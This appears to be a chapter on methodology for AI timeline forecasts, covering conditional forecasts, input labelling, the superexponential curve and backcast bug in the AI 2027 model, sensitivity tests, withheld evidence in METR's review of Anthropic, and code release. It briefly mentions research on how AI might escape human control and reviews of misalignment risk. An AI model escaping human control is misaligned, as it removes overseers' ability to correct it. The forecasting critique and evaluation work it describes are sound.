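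Anthropic had published no other forecasts, so Greenblatt wrote some for it by working backwards from March 2027. He took the timeline in *AI 2027* and compressed it to 60% of its length. On this path, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and by December it can do all their work. Greenblatt himself expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. He also wrote in advance that he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15% if June 2026 looked like the faster path, with AI usually finishing tasks that take engineers several weeks.

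The deadline is still seven months away, and the 6% is Greenblatt's estimate from 2025. Progress has since been faster than he expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the increase.

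### Units, conditions and wording

A forecaster who predicts a speedup needs to say what is speeding up and what it is being compared with, because a factor of two can mean very different things. When Greenblatt wrote that AI might make research engineers twice as fast, he meant that its help would be worth as much to the company as if they all did their engineering work, including meetings, at twice the speed. That is much less than doubling the pace of AI progress, which also depends on things like computing power. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's factor of two is for the pace of progress itself, so it is a far stronger claim than a factor of two for engineers.

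Some definitions are easy to understand but hard to check. In its current forecasts, the AI Futures Project mainly predicts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is simpler than that of a superhuman coder, which specifies 30 copies per engineer and 5% of computing power. But no company is likely to face that choice, so even insiders will have to infer whether an AI meets the definition from estimates of how much it helps.

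In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median for the Automated Coder is January 2030, Kokotajlo's is November 2027 and Halstead's is January 2029. All three dates are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". A conditional forecast is narrower than the forecast most readers have in mind. If someone agrees with Kokotajlo on every technical point but sees a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to rule out November 2027, their probability of an Automated Coder by then is 60% of 50%, or 30%, and their median is later.

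A condition can also fail only in part. The update came out in mid-August. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Read strictly, the condition had already failed, though nobody would discard the forecast over a delay of a few weeks. Forecasters can avoid an argument later by deciding in advance how long a slowdown must last before it counts, and whether it cancels the forecast or shifts its dates by the length of the delay.

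The wording of a question can matter more than any condition. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and much of the gap must come from the wording. The answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents estimated the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. A consistent forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2047 should also name 2047 as the year when the chance reaches 50%.

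A simulation's output avoids this inconsistency because both answers come from one distribution. But inputs that forecasters set by judgement are as prone to it as any survey answer. Forecasters can guard against this by answering the question in both forms and publishing both answers if they differ.

### Measured, extrapolated or guessed

Each input to a model needs a value, a range, a reason, and a label for where the value came from. The label is "measured" if the value comes from data about the present, "extrapolated" if it extends a trend in such data, and "guessed" if it rests on judgement. Forecasters adjust many measured values, and each adjustment needs its own label.

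A simple model in the August 2026 update makes a good example because it has only three inputs. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is $u_0$ today and $u_A$ for an Automated Coder, and $D$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_A - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

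With Kokotajlo's medians, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 2 | A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. A survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4. | Guessed, between two measurements |
| Doubling time of the part above 1 | 5 months | Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. | Extrapolated, then adjusted by judgement |
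| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20 | The full AI Futures Model gives 32. | Guessed |

Lifland and colleagues gave a reason for each value, so other people can undo any step. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that matters less for the doubling time. If they always overstate the part of their estimate above 1 by the same factor, that part still grows at the right rate.

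In the surveys, that part rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The later survey covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. A reader who would rather not defer to them can use 3.5 months instead, which moves the date from May 2028 to November 2027.

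The ranges show which inputs most need work. The Automated Coder's uplift is a guess, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. Today's uplift matters far more, since a value of 4 gives September 2027 and a value of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. Better studies could also measure today's uplift precisely sooner than they could the other inputs.

The model assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but the table doesn't list this assumption. Lifland and colleagues expect the doubling time to shrink somewhat in reality. Assumptions about the shape of a trend can matter more than any of the listed inputs, but they are easy to leave out because they aren't numbers.

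### A growth curve without an equation

The *AI 2027* timelines forecast contained an assumption of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic described their superexponential curve for time horizons in a sentence, without an equation: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Readers need some algebra to see what this implies.

Let $H_0$ be the time horizon at the start, $T_0$ the time that the first doubling takes, and $\alpha$ the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The second doubling takes $T_0(1-\alpha)$, the third takes $T_0(1-\alpha)^2$, and so on. Adding up the first $n$ doublings gives a geometric series:

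$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of doublings completed by time $t$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

After $n$ doublings the horizon is $H_0 \times 2^n$, so

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative because $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero, which it reaches at $t = T_0/\alpha$. In the *AI 2027* forecast, $T_0$ was 4.5 months and $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. After that, the bracket is negative and the formula gives complex numbers, which have no meaning as time horizons.

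| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 42 | 14 million hours | 160 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

The two curves are almost the same for the first year. Then the faster one rises from about a week's work to several thousand years' work in 18 months.

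The starting horizon $H_0$ doesn't appear in $T_0/\alpha$, so it doesn't affect the date when the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user ran the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon couldn't do anything, yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The equation explains the result. On the superexponential curve, with central values and no speedup from AI helping with research, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, adds almost 36 doublings but delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, for a total of 45. On the steady curve, the same change would add a delay of more than 13 years. Fewer than half of the simulation's runs used the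 superexponential curve, which explains why the median moved so much further than the most likely date.

Lifland later answered this test in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He holds that the speed of doubling depends on what AI can do rather than on the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which amounts to shifting the curve to the right. On the shifted curve, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years to complete its first doubling and about 159 years to reach 15 minutes.

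This is a good answer to the absurd case, but it relies on an assumption that the original description left out, that $H_0$ and $T_0$ belong together and nobody should change one alone. Printing the equation with a note saying so would have prevented the misunderstanding. The answer also doesn't address the more important point, that the date of the infinity depends entirely on two numbers, the doubling time and $\alpha$. Data gave some support to the doubling time, but $\alpha$ was 10% in every run of the original simulation, with no range and no reason for that figure. With the same first doubling, an $\alpha$ of 5% would move the infinity from 45 months to 90, and 15% would move it to 30.

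Lifland admits that the team spent little time comparing curves before publication and chose a simple one. He also concedes that the original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped. One of its arguments was that AI companies now release their models sooner after training than they used to. titotal pointed out that, if so, early models were finished longer before their release than recent ones. True growth would then have been slower than release dates suggest, which would weaken the case for superexponential growth.

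The forecast now rests mainly on two other arguments. The first starts from the definition of a time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is built, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument when they introduced time horizons.

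One objection is that even a very capable AI might fail at sufficiently long tasks. Lifland responds with the example of human programmers working at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one works, which exceeds the 80% needed for the horizon if the programmers can recognise a success. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when a project fails because its basic plan was wrong. Lifland accepts that the horizon might stay finite, but thinks it less likely.

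The second argument is that later doublings should come more easily, because they depend on skills that carry over from one long project to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, of which there is a great deal to learn, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking a project into parts, and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks together.

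Both arguments make superexponential growth more plausible, and because of them the forecasters would now give it a probability above their original 45%. Neither argument supports the particular curve. Lifland grants that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential for years and then turn sharply upwards. When he estimated how much easier doublings become, before working out what his answers implied, he got about 7% per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. A constant 10% fits neither range well. For the next model he kept the same type of curve with a central value of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly, and described the choice as highly uncertain. The 8% is still a guess, but readers can now see that it is one and how he arrived at it.

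### Model output and overall view

However carefully forecasters label their inputs, the model will leave things out. They should publish what it produces and what they themselves believe as two separate numbers, with the reasons for the difference. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032. He gave two main reasons for the delay of a year and a half:

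- The model probably contained mistakes and limitations that nobody had found yet.
- A shortage of training data might slow progress down, and the model didn't represent data separately.

He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085, and published a list of the other adjustments he had considered.

Readers who see only "late 2030" might not allow for undiscovered faults in the model, while readers who see only "mid-2032" might add another year or two for faults that the forecast already allows for. Giving both numbers also lets critics find out what they disagree with. Anyone who runs the model with Lifland's parameters should get late 2030, and a different result points to an error in the code or its description. Rerunning the model won't produce mid-2032, because Lifland made the final adjustment using his own judgment.

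Publishing both numbers also lets readers check, over time, whether a forecaster's adjustments are any good. In April 2025 Lifland set his overall median for a superhuman coder more than a year later than his preferred method's result, to allow for unknown problems. By December 2025, after critics and the authors had found some of those problems, he thought the later date looked closer to the truth. If he had published only the later date, nobody could have told that his judgement had improved on his model.

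In December 2025, the model gave Kokotajlo a date of 2029 for the Automated Coder, but progress over the previous five years made him feel that it would come sooner. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and added a year to the model's date out of caution. In August 2026, he adjusted in the other direction. The simple uplift model gave him May 2028, but his overall median, which also drew on time horizons and AI companies' revenue, was November 2027.

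### Evidence that readers cannot see

Another reason Kokotajlo gave, in December 2025, was that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines. Many of the best-informed forecasters also have private information, because much of the strongest evidence about AI progress is inside the companies.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview staff and see measurements from training, the test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*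 (2026) had set out the company's general policy of showing outside evaluators safety information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, and having them publish their conclusions.

The arrangement requires the public to trust the evaluators' judgement, which mattered a great deal in this case. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff were unsure how to put it together. Readers lose more when ambiguous evidence is removed than when clear evidence is, because they might have found a better interpretation. A field will also struggle to develop standards if it depends on judgements that nobody else can examine. Cotra had raised a similar worry in September, arguing that the science of how AI might escape human control is very young and that companies don't make the kind of structured claims an outsider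 could verify.

A company's own summary can also mislead without containing anything false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the central estimate with its range would have avoided the problem, and it's hard to see how those numbers could have helped a rival build better AI.

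METR did disclose the gap in its evidence. Its agreement let it say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It quoted Anthropic's reason and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, described every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

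Earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and their conclusions didn't change. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about such reviews in general, because such a statement can appear only in a review that the company allowed to be published. The three reviewers also saw only the company's internal report, so the absence of removals doesn't mean they had more evidence than the METR team whose report had most of its evidence removed.

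Forecasters who use private evidence can do much of what METR did, and some things that it could not. They can say what kind of evidence it is, who is withholding it and why. They can usually say which direction it points, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025, and sometimes give a number. In the August 2026 update, he cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive. Readers couldn't check the estimate, but they knew whose it was, what it measured and which input it had influenced.

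The most useful step would be to publish the forecast twice, once using only public evidence and once using all the evidence. Other people can then reproduce the first version, and the difference between the two shows how much they have to take on trust. This difference may be small. By Mowshowitz's account, adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models to an index of test scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But the added data points made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. A forecaster who can't share such data points can still report that they exist and which explanation they count against.

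## Testing the model before release

Forecasters can write down every assumption and still publish a model that does something they never intended. Five checks can find such faults before release: running the model once at its central values, running it backwards, changing each parameter, changing the shape of the main curve, and asking someone else to read the code. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast illustrates the value of these checks, because it was released without some of them and titotal carried out the missing ones afterwards.

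### A single run at central values

A simulation's main output is a spread of dates, which can look reasonable even when the paths leading to those dates don't. The simplest check is to run the model once, with every parameter at its central value, and plot every quantity it calculates along the way. In the *AI 2027* model, those quantities are the time horizon and the factor by which AI speeds up research.

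When titotal did this, the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential turned out to grow faster than an exponential. Each doubling takes the same time until the model adds AI's help with research, which makes each one quicker than the last. The calculation was correct, but a reader who expected steady growth could have picked this curve without realising that it speeds up. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note to the label.

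A single run can also show that two parts of a model are inconsistent. For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland estimated how long AI would need to learn to handle large codebases by assuming that time horizons would be doubling every three months at that stage. But the simulation already used a doubling time of about three months when the horizon was two and a half hours. On the superexponential curve, the eight doublings between those points would have cut the doubling time by more than half. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that the estimates might be inconsistent.

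A run with inputs at their central values doesn't show the spread of outcomes, and it may not end at the median date. If a model adds up several gaps that each have a small chance of being very long, the median of the total is larger than the sum of the medians. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked this for the time-horizon method and found little difference. For their own plots, they chose a run more carefully, taking all the runs that ended in the median month and picking the one closest to the middle of that group.

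### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs the model from the present into the past, where forecasters can compare its output with what happened. To produce one, titotal only had to make the simulation's time step negative. The result exposed the most important error in the code.

The error was in the multiplier for AI's help with research on better algorithms, where 1 means no help. Lifland's central values were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, and the model needed a rule for the values in between. If $s$ is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the published code used

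$$v(s) = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{s}$$

Halfway, this gives the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5:

$$v(s) = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{s}$$

Halfway, this gives a speedup of 1 plus the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or about 1.87. Lifland reasoned that going from a 10% speedup to 20% should be about as hard as going from 20% to 40%.

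The table compares the two formulas when a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away at the 2024 pace, which was roughly the model's central estimate.

| Months of progress from the start | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| −15 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 45 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas start and end at the right values, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the problem. Checking the future values might not have either, since nobody knows whether 3.06 is too high for an AI that doesn't exist yet. But the past values are impossible. For dates three months or more before the start, the published formula gives values below 1, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Using Jurkovic's central values, titotal got an overall pace of about 0.6 for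 2022, while Jurkovic estimated in the same document that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms, which the multiplier speeds up, and half from computing power, which it doesn't. This shortens the 60-month path to about 31 months with the published code and 39 with the intended formula. In the full simulation, fixing this one error moved Lifland's median nine months later.

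Lifland and Kokotajlo then tested the corrected version. Before looking at its backcast, six people, including the two of them and Jurkovic, estimated how much past AI models had sped up research. The corrected curve matched their estimates to within the uncertainty. Nobody has measured those past speedups, so the test shows only that the model now matches its authors' beliefs, which the published code did not.

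### When a good fit means little

titotal also compared the model's past time horizons with METR's measurements. In the published version, the exponential curve fitted them fairly well and the superexponential curve fitted badly. Fixing the bug reversed this. The superexponential curve now fitted well, while the exponential one missed the three earliest models by a wide margin.

The bug had made the exponential curve look good. The curve used a doubling time of 4.5 months, much shorter than METR's long-run figure of seven, so its horizons for early models should have been far too short. But the faulty multiplier made past research very slow, which stretched out the doublings and hid the mismatch. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute much of the superexponential curve's good fit to luck, since they ran no backcast before publication. They say they would have noticed the bug and fixed it if they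 had run one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that backcasts should not be the "be-all end-all". METR's measurements were a single noisy series of 11 AI models, combining three sets of tasks with different properties. The tasks used for the earliest models took people only seconds, and Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that the resulting horizons mean much. A trend can also change. If growth sped up in 2024, a curve based on the new pace should be expected to miss older models.

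This is a good defence of the exponential curve, which fits poorly because of a deliberate choice about which years to trust. It doesn't work for the multiplier, because no view about recent trends implies that AI was a hindrance in 2022. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that backcasts matter more for the multiplier. They also accept that data too weak to count against superexponential growth can't support it either. titotal was therefore right to demand an explanation for every mismatch, but an explained mismatch doesn't necessarily invalidate a model. Forecasters can make such explanations more convincing by writing down, before they run the backcast, which past points they expect to miss and why.

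The successor model starts its simulations in 2012, so every run includes past years, and the team used estimates of past speedups to help choose its parameters. That is a sensible use of scarce evidence, but it means agreement with those estimates is no longer an independent test of the model. For an independent test, forecasters have to set some of the data aside, choose the parameters without them, and then compare the model's output with them.

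### Changing the parameters

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the result depends on. Lifland published one in May 2025 for seven changes to the model, all of which Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired. In the time-horizon method, allowing for diminishing returns to research moved the median 13 months later. Making superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons added five months. New projections for research staff and computing power didn't move the median at all. Critics can use these results to see which inputs are worth arguing about. The seven separate effects total 21 months, but all the changes together moved the median by 18.

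When a range replaced the fixed 10% by which each doubling shortened, the median moved by only one month. The 10% figure could still matter, because a range makes some runs faster and others slower, which can leave the median in place even though a different central value would move it a long way. A forecaster therefore has to test different centres for each range as well as wider ranges.

The result of a sensitivity test also depends on how far the forecaster changes the assumption. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores would level off at about 2.0, and they forecast when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans. They reported that raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by around half a year, which they described as not much. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.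 Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that METR's estimates and existing human scores supported a higher ceiling. This is good evidence that a score of 1.5 is possible, but weaker evidence that AI would reach it by the forecast date. They have since added that the claim about the ceiling's small effect holds only within the range they tested.

Forecasters should also look at more than one feature of the output. When titotal switched off AI's help with research in Lifland's version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the most likely date barely changed, but the median moved four years later. Anyone who compared only the peaks of the two graphs would have concluded that the assumption made little difference.

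### Changing the shape of the curve

A forecast also depends on the forecaster's choice of curve, which varying the parameters does not test. To show how much this choice matters, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal's six curves, each with its own justification, show the same thing. The table gives the date when each reaches six working weeks, Jurkovic's requirement for a superhuman coder, and ten working years, Lifland's.

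| Assumption behind the curve | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest models don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole series | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
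| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. Some fit only if the reader accepts a reason for ignoring part of the data. Time has since counted against the fastest curve, because in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected even the Automated Coder to be more than a year away.

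The demonstration shows that the 2025 data could not settle the date, but not which curve to use. titotal thought METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to 11 points, since a model with six or more parameters can fit almost anything. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that simpler is better, other things being equal, but say that if they left out a factor they believed in, they would just have to adjust for it by hand afterwards. METR's line doesn't avoid the problem either, since it is one of the six curves and assumes that the trend won't change.

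The original forecast allowed for exponential, superexponential and slowing growth, but the simulation blended them into a single distribution. Readers would have learned much more from a separate date for each shape. Kokotajlo later gave separate dates in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed his date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential curve followed the recent four-month doubling time instead of the longer trend, the date was 2030, so the choice of years to fit mattered almost as much as the choice of curve.

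Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in this comparison. Someone who believes in a different curve probably interprets time horizons differently, and so has a different estimate of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

### Having someone else read the code

The *AI 2027* simulation had only about 300 lines of code. When titotal read them, it became clear that the simulation never used the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which the graphs had obscured. Each forecaster had entered by hand a range of dates for when AI would match the best humans, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up listed these ranges, as titotal acknowledged after first missing them, but readers could easily assume that the fitted curve produced them. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since clarified that the curve only informed their judgement.

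Comparing a program with its description can reveal where the two differ, but not errors that they share. The write-up said that the rate of progress rises "exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate". The faulty formula does exactly that, so a reader comparing the two would have approved it. titotal, who had both, thought the formula was an unjustified choice rather than a mistake. Only Lifland knew what he had meant the formula to do, and he needed the backcast to see that the code did something else.

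Finding other faults takes a reader who knows the subject. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would go on improving twice as fast forever, but ideas get harder to find as a field advances. The AI Futures Project says it had not realised it was making this assumption. The code ran correctly, and comparing it with the write-up would not have revealed the problem. Economists who study research could have spotted it, because they have models of diminishing returns. Davidson had already used one in his takeoff model.

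### The critique of Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model had been tested more by the time it came out in 2023. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where anyone can change the parameters, along with results from 10,000 random samples and a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum still found a strange result by changing two parameters at once.

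In Davidson's model, training an AI that can do all cognitive work takes $10^{36}$ elementary calculations with 2022 algorithms. Training one that can do 20% of the work takes 10,000 times fewer. When AI has automated 6% of the work, investors notice its potential and spending rises sharply. The critic supposed that the hardest tasks were a thousand times harder to automate than Davidson thought, but left the requirement for 20% unchanged. The model then predicted that AI would automate the first 6% about two and a half years earlier.

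Learning that the hardest tasks are harder is no reason to expect the easiest ones sooner. The explanation was in the code, which calculated every level of automation from just two numbers. If $R$ is the requirement for all tasks and $G$ is the gap between that and the requirement for 20%, then the requirement for 5% is

$$R_{5\%} = \frac{R}{G^{\,9.5/7}}$$

Raising $R$ and $G$ by the same factor leaves the 20% level unchanged but lowers the 5% level, because the exponent here is greater than 1.

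| Share of cognitive work | Davidson's central values | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ | $10^{35}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 10% | $10^{31.1}$ | $10^{30.5}$ |
| 5% | $10^{30.6}$ | $10^{29.5}$ |

The requirement for 5% drops to about a twelfth of its former value. This odd result appears only when both parameters change together, so changing one at a time would not have revealed it.

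This was a simplification, unlike the *AI 2027* bug, which was a mistake. Davidson suggested as a reason for it that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% level, they may well be bunched together below it. But it conflicted with his stated expectation that the gap between 1% and 20% would be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%. In the code, the first 20% spanned a factor of only 100, while the rest spanned a factor of 10,000.

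The critic wrote an alternative in which the levels below 20% don't depend on the hardest tasks. Adjusting it to match Davidson's view of the early gap brought AGI forward by a little over two years. So the headline date of about 2040 was fairly robust to this assumption. It was much more sensitive to the input data, which later moved it by about a decade.

Davidson's general conclusions were more fragile. One was that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. This holds in the model if only the gap changes. The critic argued that whatever slows takeoff could also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers and rule out models that are expensive to run. When those assumptions also changed, a slower takeoff went with later AGI. Before drawing a general conclusion from a model, forecasters need to ask which of its parameters would change together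 in the real world.

### How much testing is enough

Testing delays publication, and a forecast about the next few years loses value the later it is published. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Lifland argued that a more rigorous model would have taken a lot longer and probably led to similar conclusions about whether AGI in 2027 was plausible. He was probably right about plausibility, since the corrected model still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

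His argument justifies leaving out improvements better than it justifies skipping checks. Modelling diminishing returns required new equations and estimates, whereas the backcast required only a negative time step, and titotal did the entire critique in spare time. Even a team on a tight deadline can plot one run, extend it into the past, and switch off the two or three most important assumptions. Arranging for an outside reader takes longer, but the reader can start while the team is still writing.

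Beyond that minimum, how much testing a model needs depends on how precise a claim the forecasters want to make. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon method ran from October 2025 to 2039, and a nine-month error hardly affects a range that wide. The same error matters a great deal for a median of August 2027, because it moves the median into 2028. A team that publishes only the range can reasonably stop testing sooner than one that names a year.

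More testing also lets forecasters allow less for undiscovered faults. Lifland allowed less for them in the successor model than in the original because the team had tested the successor much more thoroughly. Some allowance was still necessary. Within ten days of release, the team had to correct its published results, which moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder slightly later. In August 2026, it replaced an approximation that had made the model's dates too early.

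## Releasing the model so that others can rerun and extend it

titotal could run the *AI 2027* simulation backwards, and so expose the faulty multiplier, only because the team had published its code. A stranger who wants to reproduce a forecast needs:

1. the code, including the code that draws the figures
2. the data behind any fitted trend
3. a file listing every parameter with its range
4. a labelled copy of all this that stays the same after publication
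5. a licence, because copyright law may let people read published code without letting them adapt it

Small omissions can make a forecast hard to reproduce. To titotal, the *AI 2027* code appeared to start the simulation on whatever date the computer's clock showed. If so, the same command could give a different forecast a month later. Forecasters should also publish the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Without it, someone who gets a slightly different median can't tell whether the cause is chance or a mistake.

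Figures are easy to forget when releasing a model. One widely shared *AI 2027* graph showed a curve rising through METR's time horizons, and Scott Alexander called it the forecast's prediction. titotal couldn't find the curve in the code. According to a caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model, and agreed after plotting real simulation runs next to it that it didn't represent them.

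### What four teams released

Davidson's model came out as a website and as code, both programmed by Epoch AI. The website has a "playground" for changing parameters, a comparison of scenarios and an interactive account of the mathematics. The code, called *Full Takeoff Model*, is harder to use because the user has to copy a spreadsheet of inputs, edit it, make it public and give its address to the program. The code has a licence, but it opens with a warning that it needs cleaning up and isn't recommended reading. Its history contains 692 saved changes and no numbered release, so anyone trying to reproduce a figure from 2023 has to work out which version of the code produced it.

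The code for the *AI 2027* forecast, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* (posted by uvafan on the code-sharing site GitHub), is easier to follow. The inputs for the timelines simulation are in one file, each method has its own command, and the original version and the May 2025 revision are in separate folders, so anyone can run both and compare them. But running the code reproduces only the arithmetic and can't check the intuitive judgement behind the forecast. A note added to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast page in December 2025 says that the forecast relies substantially on such judgement.

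*GATE* (2025) comes with an online "sandbox" where users can change policies as well as parameters. The paper explains the technology to economists and the economics to AI researchers. Without these explanations, each group could check only half of the model.

The AI Futures Model has the most convenient website. Five main sliders control the most influential parameters, and checkboxes switch off whole features. Each forecaster's settings have a permanent label with a name and date, and one link can open several forecasts together. Lifland and colleagues used such a link in August 2026 to compare their forecasts for the Automated Coder. The comparison shows that the three disagree mainly about how long it might take if things go slowly. Their dates for a 10% chance fall within five months of each other, in the first half of 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance are April 2030 for Kokotajlo,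 January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

The AI Futures Project's home page also lets visitors share a forecast, or upload one as a file and see it plotted beside the team's own. Epidemic forecasters go further by having many teams submit predictions in the same format.

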